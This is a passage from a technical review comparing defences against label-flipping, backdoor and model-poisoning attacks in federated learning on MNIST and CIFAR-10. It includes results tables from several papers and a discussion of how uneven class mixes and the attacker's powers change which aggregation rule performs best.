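FLTrust has a further problem with networks that use batch normalisation, such as ResNet-18, which rescales the inputs to a layer by their mean and variance. The network stores running averages of both for use after training, and each client's update includes them along with the parameters. Rahman and colleagues found that FLTrust's reference code rescales these averages with the rest of the update. If the stored variance is 1.0 and a client lowers it by 0.6, doubling the length of the update would make the new variance -0.2, but a variance can't be negative. This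 is probably why the loss stopped being a finite number in some rounds of all three of their CIFAR-10 runs with moderately uneven data.

Leaving the stored values out of the rescaling prevented these failures, but accuracy in the same setting was 57.8%, compared with 69.2% for the reference code. With evenly divided data, the two versions were within one percentage point of each other. The paper doesn't explain the gap. A published result for FLTrust on CIFAR-10 can therefore depend on an implementation detail unrelated to how the method assigns trust.

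Averaging the stored values causes problems even without FLTrust. If two equally large clients have means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1, the variance of their combined data is 2, but the average of their variances is 1. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that this bias can ruin a model's predictions when clients' data differ. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) describes good global values for the mean and variance as still hard to obtain.

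AntiFLipper needs no clean images, but it gives the server the number of images of each class that every client has. For hospitals, these counts could reveal how many patients have each diagnosis. Ordinary updates already leak some of this information. In one test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a single update was enough to identify which classes were present in a client's five images, but only with a carefully tuned method. When the server had only the combined update of five or ten clients, its estimates of the class counts were worse than a uniform guess. Secure aggregation, which gives the server only combined updates, would therefore hide much of what the reports disclose.

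The server needs only the totals over all clients to compute the pooled accuracies. Rahman and colleagues propose summing the counts with secure aggregation, then having each client calculate its own residual and send only that. They haven't implemented this, and the direction check would still require the server to see each client's last layer.

Client reports add little communication or computation. A report for ten classes takes 84 bytes, compared with about 87,000 for the small MNIST network, and the extra evaluation adds 6.8% to a client's training time. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the server needed 173 milliseconds per round for AntiFLipper, about the same as for plain averaging. FLTrust took 1,269 milliseconds, not counting the server's own training.

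## Does one defence work against both attack types?

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found experimental flaws that create a false sense of security. Designers also tend to choose the attacks they test their defences on. Experiments that run several defences against the same attacks are better evidence, but few give targeted and untargeted attackers the same powers.

### A benchmark with both goals

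Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against eight untargeted and seven targeted attacks, using two datasets, two class mixes and two training schedules (one or five local epochs per round), for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round. The table gives averages, in percent, over the attacks, class mixes and schedules. DnC takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which clients' updates vary most, and discards the updates that lie furthest along it.

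| Defence | Untargeted, MNIST accuracy | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 accuracy | Targeted, MNIST accuracy | Targeted, MNIST ASR | Targeted, CIFAR-10 accuracy | Targeted, CIFAR-10 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 90.1 | 42.4 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 89.0 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| RFA | 59.5 | 66.8 | 94.8 | 62.5 | 75.5 | 51.7 |
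| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 88.4 | 29.1 | 61.8 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 32.5 | 68.0 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 87.5 | 27.8 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 18.8 | 71.3 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 86.9 | 53.2 | 69.5 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 95.3 | 22.2 | 67.8 | 17.9 |

On MNIST, FLTrust comes close to working against both attack types, with the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks and the lowest ASR under targeted ones. On CIFAR-10 it again had the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks succeeded on almost half of the images. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan had the lowest ASRs on CIFAR-10, but they did worse than plain averaging under untargeted attacks on MNIST. FLAME was never the best defence against untargeted attacks, but none of its results were very bad.

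Zhang and colleagues first recommend Krum and Multi-Krum against data poisoning and FLAME against model poisoning. But after a further test on MNIST, they name FLAME as the best defence against data poisoning, and FLTrust and DnC as the best against model poisoning. That test used only the strongest attacks and four defences, with 5, 10 or 24 attackers among 50 clients. As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with FLTrust or DnC. Under targeted attacks, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated most.

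### Different goals, different powers

All eight of the untargeted attacks are model poisoning. Some of the attackers see the honest clients' updates and design their own to pass a distance check. In the MinMax attack, for example, the attacker starts from the honest average $\bar g$, picks a harmful direction $p$, and looks for the largest step $\gamma$ for which

$$\max_i \|\bar g + \gamma p - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|,$$

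where $i$ and $j$ run over the honest clients. The malicious update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, which leaves Krum little to detect. Someone who only flips labels can't adjust an update this way. Krum's poor results against these attacks therefore don't tell us how it handles untargeted data poisoning.

The targeted averages have a different problem, because they mostly measure backdoors:

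| Targeted attack | Type | Average ASR, MNIST | Average ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | data poisoning | 26.6% | 9.1% |
| BadNets (simple trigger) | data poisoning | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Distributed backdoor | hybrid | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| Model replacement | hybrid | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge-case backdoor (rare images) | hybrid | 59.7% | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | hybrid | 52.2% | 25.5% |
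| Alternating minimisation | hybrid | 43.0% | 5.1% |

Label flipping is only one of the seven attacks, and a weak one. By default, attackers falsify 20 of the 64 images in each batch, so more than two thirds of a label-flipping attacker's labels may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues average each attack over the defences and each defence over the attacks, so they give no figure for individual pairings such as Krum against label flipping.

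*SRFed* (2026), a newer paper on a privacy-preserving defence, has the same confound. Its targeted attackers relabel 0 as 4 on MNIST and airplanes as deer on CIFAR-10, while its untargeted attackers send random noise instead of a trained update (the Gaussian attack).

Attacks with the same goal can do very different amounts of damage, depending on what the attackers can change. In Kritharakis and colleagues' experiments, half of the ten clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging. Attackers who flipped every label lowered accuracy to 36.7% on MNIST and 31.8% on CIFAR-10. When they instead reversed the sign of their updates, accuracy was 9.8% on MNIST and 1.9% on CIFAR-10, the latter well below the 10% expected from guessing. The trimmed mean did no better than averaging against either attack, as expected when half of the clients are malicious.

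Han, Song and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct comparison in *FedMID*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them attackers, and the server drew ten clients per round. The clients' class mixes were moderately uneven. In one of the two untargeted attacks, the attackers trained on random labels. In the other, they averaged the honest updates and shifted every parameter by a multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

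| Defence | Random labels | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 72.8 | 66.9 |
| RFA | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| DnC | 72.4 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| FoolsGold | 18.6 | 70.5 |

Multi-Krum, RFA and DnC perform better than plain averaging against random labels but worse against crafted updates. FLTrust shows the opposite pattern. FLTrust may therefore have outperformed Krum in Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests mainly because the attackers could craft updates, rather than because the attacks were untargeted.

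FoolsGold, which removes clients whose updates resemble each other, differs most in effectiveness between the two attack types. The formula for crafted updates gives every attacker the same update, so FoolsGold detects them easily. Attackers with random labels send updates unlike anyone else's, so FoolsGold probably gives them more weight than the honest clients.

The same distinction weakens the argument in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) that defences against targeted attacks don't solve the untargeted problem. In their account, targeted attackers train towards the same goal every round, while untargeted attackers fabricate updates with no consistent direction. Their defence therefore looks for clients that aren't training. But a client that flips every label by a fixed rule does train towards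 a fixed goal, so it could pass the checks on whether its model approaches the global one and on the angle between its successive updates. Only the third check, which measures performance on validation data, seems likely to catch it.

### When attackers flip every class

Rahman and colleagues tested only untargeted data poisoning, using their swap of neighbouring labels. The table gives the results with 40% attackers and evenly divided data, averaged over three runs.

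| Dataset and defence | Accuracy | ASR | Detection recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain averaging | 49.6% | 49.2% | none excluded | none excluded |
| MNIST, median | 97.5% | 0.3% | none excluded | none excluded |
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 98.7% | 0.1% | 100% | 3% |
| MNIST, FLAME | 98.7% | 0.1% | 100% | 11% |
| MNIST, LFighter | 98.7% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST, FLTrust | 97.5% | 0.2% | 99% | 50% |
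| MNIST, AntiFLipper | 98.7% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 42.1% | 36.4% | none excluded | none excluded |
| CIFAR-10, median | 62.9% | 13.1% | none excluded | none excluded |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 72.9% | 3.1% | 100% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 71.1% | 3.3% | 100% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, LFighter | 73.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 63.1% | 13.2% | 79% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 3.1% | 100% | 0% |

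(FLTrust here is the reference code. The version that leaves the batch-normalisation values alone reached 63.9% on CIFAR-10, with 38% recall and 22% false positives.)

Every defence works on MNIST, where the best and worst differ by only 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the median and FLTrust finish about ten points behind the others, a gap that testing only on MNIST would not reveal.

If 40% of the values for a parameter come from attackers and all lie on the same side of the honest values, the median shifts towards the attackers until only a sixth of the honest values lie between it and them. For normally distributed honest values, that is 0.97 standard deviations from the honest average. Late in training on MNIST, honest clients probably differ so little that a shift of this size does no harm. On CIFAR-10 they differ more, so the median recovers only about two thirds of the accuracy that the best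 defence recovers.

FLTrust's false positives may occur because the server's update contains little more than noise once the model fits the server's 100 images well. An honest update's direction could then be unrelated to the server's, which would make its trust score zero about half the time. FLTrust did exclude half of the honest clients on both datasets. Swapping every label can still make an attacker's update point away from the server's, which would explain the high recall.

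Multi-Krum's false positives follow from the number of updates it keeps. Rahman and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, $f$. If it keeps $n-f-2$ updates, it must drop two honest clients even when it ranks every client correctly. That is 17% of the 12 honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 3% of the 60 on MNIST, which matches the table. Dropping them does almost no harm when the data is evenly divided, because the remaining clients hold every class.

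### Random labels and backdoors in the same experiment

Han and colleagues also tested a targeted attack limited to data poisoning. The attackers added a 5-by-5-pixel pattern to a corner of some of their images and gave those images a chosen label. The researchers therefore tested the same defences against both targeted and untargeted attacks, with the same dataset and number of attackers.

Their own defence, FedMID, compares what clients' models compute instead of comparing parameters. Two networks can have different parameters and still give identical outputs. In a two-layer network, for instance, reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$ changes the weights but not the result:

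$$\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^\top W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2.$$

Han and colleagues also trained five copies of ResNet-18 from the same starting point on the same images, in different random orders. The copies' parameters diverged, but the relations between their internal outputs hardly changed.

In FedMID, the server feeds $M$ images of random noise to every client's model. At each layer $l$ it measures the distance between the outputs for every pair of images, which gives a matrix $S_i^{(l)}$ for client $i$. It then compares clients $i$ and $j$ by

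$$\mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(i,j) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b}\left|S_i^{(l)}[a,b] - S_j^{(l)}[a,b]\right|.$$

A client's anomaly score at a layer is its median distance from the other clients. The server rescales these scores, averages them over the layers, and gives less weight to clients with high scores. At least half of the clients always keep full weight. The client with the highest score always gets no weight, so the server discards an honest client even in a round without attackers.

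The next table uses the most even class mix that Han and colleagues tried (a Dirichlet parameter of 5). FedCPA is an earlier defence that compares which parameters matter most and least in each client's update.

| Defence | Random labels, accuracy | Backdoor, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.0% | 61.6% |
| Median | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| RFA | 84.1% | 28.5% |
| DnC | 84.2% | 25.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.3% | 23.9% |
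| FLTrust | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| FoolsGold | 23.1% | 73.8% |
| FedCPA | 83.4% | 10.8% |
| FedMID | 84.3% | 11.1% |

FedCPA and FedMID did well against both attacks. Their ASRs of about 11% may mean that the backdoor had practically no effect. In the moderately uneven setting, FedMID's ASR was 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on TinyImageNet. These rates are close to a single class's share of each dataset (10% and 0.5%), so Han and colleagues probably counted triggered images that already belonged to the target class. FedMID is less secure against attackers who know about it. When such attackers trained their models to imitate the global model's internal outputs, accuracy under random labels in the same setting fell from 74.8% to 70.5%.

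The results in the middle of the table are less certain. Han and colleagues measured a spread in ASR over the last ten rounds of 31 points with plain averaging and 15 with Multi-Krum. The table omits the trimmed mean because the paper prints the same ASR and spread for it as for Multi-Krum, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

The simple rules looked much better against backdoors in an older experiment by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10 and the digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. The median and trimmed mean were the only defences they tested against both attack types. The untargeted attackers used random labels and, in the results below, made up 5 of the 30 clients in a round. The backdoor trigger was one black pixel on the digits and a white pixel in each corner of the CIFAR-10 images.

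| Rule | EMNIST, accuracy with random labels | EMNIST, backdoor ASR | CIFAR-10, accuracy with random labels | CIFAR-10, backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.1% | 100% | 14.3% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.3% | 1.4% | 73.4% | 17.0% |
| Median | 91.6% | 1.5% | 80.9% | 18.3% |

The attackers with random labels also enlarged their updates, which makes this a hybrid attack. A single attacker among 30 clients lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.5% to 11.8%. Five attackers lowered it less because they had to share the same total enlargement. The median and trimmed mean resist such extreme values well when there are only a few. The backdoor attackers probably enlarged their updates too, since their attack halved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. But enlargement can't fully explain how the defences performed, because the backdoor attackers in the FLTrust paper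 also enlarged their updates and still defeated the median on CIFAR-10.

A defence's success can vary even between kinds of backdoor. On EMNIST, norm clipping, which shortens long updates, left an ASR of 5.3% for the pixel trigger but 87.6% for an attack on particular images chosen by the attackers. However, the length limit was 1 for the trigger and 3 for the chosen images, so the looser limit may explain the higher ASR.

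### How the rankings change

Plain averaging, the median, Multi-Krum and FLTrust appear in all three of the more recent comparisons. Their order on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack:

| Attack and measure | Source | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted model poisoning, accuracy | Zhang and colleagues | FLTrust, median, Multi-Krum, averaging |
| Swap of every label, accuracy | Rahman and colleagues | Multi-Krum, then FLTrust and median about level, averaging |
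| Random labels, accuracy | Han and colleagues | Multi-Krum, median, averaging, FLTrust |
| Seven targeted attacks, ASR | Zhang and colleagues | Multi-Krum, FLTrust, median, averaging |
| Trigger backdoor, ASR | Han and colleagues | Multi-Krum, then averaging, FLTrust and median too close to separate |

Multi-Krum ranks first in every row except untargeted model poisoning. When the data is fairly even, it is the best of these four defences against both targeted and untargeted data poisoning. FLTrust ranks first against untargeted model poisoning but last against untargeted data poisoning.

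These results partly support what the defences' designs suggest. Multi-Krum stops swaps of every class almost completely, while the median only reduces them on CIFAR-10. The median also does little against most backdoors whose updates look ordinary. By its design, RFA should behave much like the median. It does in Zhang and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-10, but in Han and colleagues' near-even setting its ASR is less than half the median's.

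Multi-Krum's low ASRs don't contradict the expectation that it will miss small targeted changes, because the changes in these tests were large. Han and colleagues' backdoor attackers falsified 50% or 80% of their images, and Zhang and colleagues' falsified about a third. None of the three comparisons gives a separate result for Multi-Krum against relabelling one class as another, where it should be weakest.

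When testing Multi-Krum, Han and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues, also assumed that the server knew how many attackers to expect, which a real server wouldn't know. A wrong number can lower accuracy. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested Bulyan on CIFAR-10 with five attackers among 30 clients and random labels, accuracy was 84.5% when Bulyan allowed for five attackers and 65.9% when it allowed for one.

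A single ranking of defences can mislead, as DnC's results show. DnC was second only to FLTrust against untargeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but last against Han and colleagues' crafted updates. *BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, likewise found that several popular attacks and defences performed worse than earlier papers had reported.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy is a reasonable way to choose a defence against an untargeted attack, because the harm is lost accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' table, the defences with the highest accuracy also have the lowest ASR. Against a targeted attack, choosing by accuracy can lead to the worst choice. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested a one-pixel backdoor on EMNIST, plain averaging had 97.4% accuracy, higher than any of the five defences they tested and higher than the 96.5% without an attack, but the backdoor worked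 on every triggered test image.

In Zhang and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-10, RFA had the highest accuracy of all the defences. Much of its lead over Multi-Krum came from the runs with uneven class mixes. With evenly divided data, RFA's average accuracy was 75.6% and Multi-Krum's was 74.1%, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.2% against RFA and 8.7% against Multi-Krum.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the images people submit carry the attacker's trigger, and count only the mistakes that the attacker wanted on those images. Using the averages for all seven attacks as a rough guide, RFA makes fewer mistakes in total only if

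$$1.5\,(1-q) > 46.5\,q,$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 3%. If a mistake chosen by the attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit falls to about 0.03%, or one image in 3,100. The server's operator can measure the 1.5 points of accuracy on clean test images, but not the 46.5 points of ASR.

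## What changes when clients hold different mixes of classes?

Defences that compare clients' updates work best when honest clients send similar updates. When clients hold different mixes of classes, a server that rejects outliers may discard updates from the only client whose images could train the model to recognise a particular class.

### How an honest client can look like an attacker

Suppose ten honest clients hold 1,000 images each. One of them, the truck owner, has 910 trucks and the other nine have 10 each, so trucks make up a tenth of all images. The network's last layer has a constant for each class. A client's first training step changes the truck constant by the fraction of the client's images that are trucks minus the probability that the model gives to trucks. An untrained model gives every class about 10%. Before the change is scaled by the step size, the truck owner raises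 the constant by about 0.81 and each of the others lowers it by about 0.09.

| Rule | Change to the truck constant |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Median | -0.09 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | -0.09 |
| Krum | -0.09 |

The mean is right, since the model already gives trucks the correct overall probability. The other rules ignore the truck owner and train the model as if trucks were 1% of the images. The model can still learn something from the other clients' 90 trucks, but it would learn nothing about trucks if the truck owner had all 1,000.

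The result resembles that of a targeted attack, because recall for one class falls to near zero while overall accuracy falls by at most ten points. But nobody has chosen which wrong label the model should predict, so it may spread its mistakes over several classes, and the attack success rate (ASR) for any one flip can stay low.

Losing the truck owner also makes a real targeted attack easier. If five of the other clients relabel their trucks as automobiles, they falsify 50 of the 1,000 truck labels, or 5%. Without the truck owner, they falsify 50 of the remaining 90, more than half.

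Some defences greatly reduce accuracy on uneven data even when every client is honest. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) tested uneven CIFAR-10 data with one gradient per client per round. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean kept accuracy at around 80%, but Krum, the median and the geometric median ended near 10%, no better than guessing. On uneven MNIST data without attackers, *Fed-Credit* (2024) measured 72.3% for FLTrust, 85.3% for Krum, 93.1% for Multi-Krum and about 96% for plain averaging, the median and the geometric median. The median and geometric median therefore don't always fail on uneven data, although MNIST is easier and the two splits may differ in how uneven they are.

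### Targeted attacks on uneven data

Li and colleagues tested an attack on MNIST in which 5 of 20 clients relabelled fives as eights. When the digits were spread evenly across clients, the attack had almost no effect under any of the four defences tested. In the uneven version, they split the clients into four groups, and 90% of each client's images came from the digits assigned to its group. The table gives recall for the three digits most affected.

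| Digit | Even data, plain averaging, no attack | Krum, uneven | Median, uneven | Trimmed mean, uneven | FLTrust, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (source) | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 (target) | 79% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 9 (not involved) | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| All digits | 84.5% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 72.5% |

Under three of the defences, the model failed to recognise any nines, even though the attackers had not poisoned that digit. Li and colleagues explain that these defences use either one client's update or a middle value, so digits that few clients hold have little influence on the model.

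The attack probably didn't succeed on the fives, though it appears to have, because a model that recognises no eights is unlikely to label fives as eights. Under Krum, the median and FLTrust, the model may have failed on both digits for the same reason it failed on the nines. Li and colleagues didn't test the uneven split without attackers or with plain averaging, so their results don't show how much of the damage the false labels caused. Their defence, which tests each client's model class by class, reached 88.3%, but it used a clean test set 5% of the size of the whole training set, and the server was given the expected number of attackers.

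The class mix also affects how many attackers LFighter is meant to handle. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* usually limits attackers to half of the clients with the source class, but when every client has only one class, it instead requires fewer attackers than clients with the target class. This is probably because a client whose only images are dogs labelled "cat" looks much like one that really has cats.

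Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on both evenly split data and data split using a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter of 0.5. The table shows MNIST results averaged over their two training schedules.

| Defence | Untargeted, accuracy, even | Untargeted, accuracy, uneven | Targeted, ASR, even | Targeted, ASR, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73% | 52% | 84% | 69% |
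| Median | 89% | 56% | 40% | 45% |
| Multi-Krum | 68% | 47% | 15% | 50% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 9% | 35% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 21% | 17% |

When clients held uneven mixes of classes, targeted attacks succeeded less often against plain averaging but three to four times as often against Multi-Krum and FLAME. These two defences therefore became worse at telling attackers from honest clients, rather than the attacks becoming stronger in general. The attacks' success rate against FLTrust barely changed, probably because the server compares each client with a balanced set of images held on the server instead of with the other clients.

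The untargeted attacks in this comparison are all model poisoning, and most of the targeted ones are backdoors. Averaged over all defences, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, a simple trigger attack, rose from 50–63% to about 90% when the MNIST data was uneven. The ASR of label flipping did not rise consistently, going from 21% to 39% on MNIST with one training schedule but falling from 26% to 21% with the other, and on CIFAR-10 it fell with both. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of uneven data on data poisoning unclear.

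### The case for plain averaging

If robust rules lose honest clients' classes, the server might do better without them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, gave this idea a theory. They consider clients that each send one gradient per round (smoothed over past rounds), computed on the same global model. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of an honest client, $\tilde g_k$ that of an attacker, and $\bar g$ the average of the honest gradients. The theory uses two limits:

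$$\|g_k - \bar g\| \le \xi \ \text{(honest clients)}, \qquad \|\tilde g_k - \bar g\| \le A \ \text{(attackers)}.$$

The number $\xi$ measures how much honest clients differ, so it grows as class mixes become more uneven. $A$ measures how far false labels can move an attacker's gradient. A model poisoner can make $A$ arbitrarily large by multiplying its update. A label flipper can't, because in the last-layer gradient $(p_k - y_k)h$, the factor in front of the features $h$ lies between -1 and 1 for any label. For a linear classifier, where $h$ is the image itself, Peng and colleagues prove that a single image's gradient is at most twice the length of the image.

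With an attacker share $\delta$, the plain mean differs from the honest average by

$$(1-\delta)\bar g + \delta \tilde g - \bar g = \delta(\tilde g - \bar g),$$

where $\tilde g$ is the attackers' average. The length of this error is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule guarantees instead that its output is within $\rho\xi$ of the honest average, where $\rho$ is a constant that depends on the rule. After long training, the remaining errors are of the order

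$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{for a robust rule}.$$

"Error" here means the average squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, which is zero when no small step would improve the model for them.

When classes are spread evenly across clients, $\xi$ is close to zero but $A$ isn't, so the robust rules have the better guarantee. $\xi$ grows as the spread becomes less even. If every honest client holds a single class that no other honest client holds, $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$, provided that the attackers' images are about as bright as the honest clients'.

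Peng and colleagues also prove a limit for every rule that doesn't know who is honest. In the worst case, its error is at least of the order

$$\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2).$$

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same gradients. In the first, a small group of clients has falsified its labels. In the second, that group is honest but has unusual data, and some of the other clients are the attackers. The server must produce the same model in both cases, but the correct answers differ by an amount proportional to $\delta$, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them. The server faces this problem with the truck owner in the example above.

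When $A$ is at most on the order of $\xi$, the plain mean's error matches this limit for any share of attackers, so Peng and colleagues call the mean "order-optimal". The trimmed mean's error is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, which is 1.6 with 10% attackers and 25 with 40%.

An order-optimal rule may not be the best one, because order-optimality ignores constant factors. With 10% attackers, the smallest $\rho$ any rule could have is 0.125. The mean would have a better guarantee than such a rule only if $0.1A < 0.125\xi$, or $A < 1.25\xi$. For nine honest clients with one digit each, the proofs alone would allow $A$ to be almost 8 times $\xi$, although Peng and colleagues measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ that were close together. The limit also describes the worst possible set of clients, so a defence can do better on ordinary images.

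The theory has other gaps. The proof that $A$ is bounded covers only linear classifiers, and the evidence for neural networks is empirical. The theorems don't apply to clients that train for several epochs, because those clients don't send gradients of the same model. The error also concerns the honest clients' overall loss, so flipping the labels of one class could keep the error small and still ruin recall for that class. A backdoor might not affect the error at all, since honest clients have no images with the trigger.

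### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, one of which was an attacker that flipped each label $b$ to $9-b$. When each client held only one class, plain averaging was the most accurate aggregation rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was generally still the most accurate with two or three attackers.

In this extreme case, each of the ten clients holds one of the ten classes, so no honest client has any images of the attacker's class. Even a perfect defence would lose that class, and the rules can differ only in how well they keep the other nine. The "untargeted" flip also becomes the same as a targeted one, because an attacker that holds only threes relabels them all as sixes. Peng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show what happened to the attacked class.

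They also varied how unevenly classes were spread across clients on MNIST, using a small two-layer network. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with no false labels, then with all of the attacker's labels flipped. Centred clipping limits how far each client's message can move the aggregate from the previous round's value, and FABA repeatedly drops the message furthest from the average.

| Dirichlet parameter | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
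|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 / 94.2 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 93.9 / 94.1 | 93.6 / 94.3 | 94.0 / 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 / 83.3 | 92.5 / 83.1 | 94.0 / 94.3 | 91.7 / 94.5 | 91.3 / 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.7 / 85.7 | 93.2 / 89.5 | 89.8 / 93.8 | 86.2 / 93.7 | 87.6 / 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 / 83.1 | 93.0 / 81.5 | 86.3 / 74.4 | 85.2 / 94.0 | 85.2 / 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 94.6 / 85.1 | 91.6 / 82.8 | 86.8 / 77.3 | 86.8 / 81.6 | 80.1 / 72.6 |

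With all labels flipped, plain averaging was the best rule only at 0.01. At 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat it by about 11 points. Plain averaging led at 0.01 because it started 3 to 14 points higher than the other rules, having no defence to lower its accuracy. It didn't resist the attack any better, losing 9.5 points to the flip, at least as many as any other rule.

LFighter shows this drawback most clearly. At 0.03, it reached 85.2% when every label was true and 94.0% when the attacker flipped all of its labels. It probably discarded the attacker when there was an obvious one, but still had to discard a group of honest clients when there wasn't.

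The same trade-off appears in training without a server, where each client averages only with its neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) again used ten clients, one of which flipped the labels of all classes. In a well-connected network, two robust rules did best with mildly uneven data, and a weighted mean was among the best when no two clients shared a class. Sparse networks favour the mean more, because an attacker that is a tenth of all clients can be a third of one client's neighbourhood. A central server combines updates from all clients, so the attacker's share stays at a tenth and the mean loses this extra advantage.

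### Where defences still help

In other experiments on uneven data, plain averaging was less accurate than the defences, so it is not always the better choice. When Rahman and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 moderately unevenly and 40% of clients swapped neighbouring labels, plain averaging reached 44.2% accuracy. The median reached 57.9%, Multi-Krum 60.8%, FLTrust 69.2% and their own AntiFLipper 72.0%. In *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), 30% of 90 clients permuted their labels at random, on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Plain averaging fell from 89.1% to 68.3%, while Krum reached 76.1%, the trimmed mean 78.9% and FLTrust 83.1%.

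The degree of unevenness explains part of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues ran four of their methods at three levels, always with 40% attackers:

| Method | Even | Moderate (1) | Strong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 41.6% |
| FLTrust (reference code) | 63.1% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 72.0% | 49.1% |

LFighter's lead over plain averaging shrinks from 31 points to 15 and then disappears, which is the direction Peng and colleagues predict. The strong-skew figures vary by 7 to 12 points between runs, so they don't show that plain averaging is better than LFighter or FLTrust there. AntiFLipper did beat plain averaging in all three runs.

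The share of attackers probably explains more. Peng and colleagues mostly used 10%, and Rahman and colleagues also found that plain averaging did as well as a defence at that share when the data were moderately uneven. The theoretical error of plain averaging grows with the square of the attacker share, so it is 16 times larger at 40% than at 10%.

Local training also differs, because clients in the theory send one gradient per round, whereas an average client in Rahman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments took about 230 steps. The limit on one gradient is little help in predicting how far an attacker's model can drift in that many steps. No experiment has varied the attacker share, the class mix and the length of local training separately, so their relative importance is still unknown.

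Shrestha and Joshi tested an intermediate case in 2026, in which 20% of 50 MNIST clients raised every label by one. Their server applies each client's update to the global model separately and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 clean images. It compares that change with the round's median because even an honest client with unusual data may lower accuracy. One version of their method gives poorly scoring clients less weight, and another also rejects clients whose scores, or whose updates' direction and length, differ greatly from the rest.

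| | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, accuracy | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean, accuracy | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Weighting by trust, accuracy | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Weighting and rejection, accuracy | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Attackers' updates accepted | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Honest updates accepted | 90.3% | 76.9% |

(The last two rows are for the version with rejection.)

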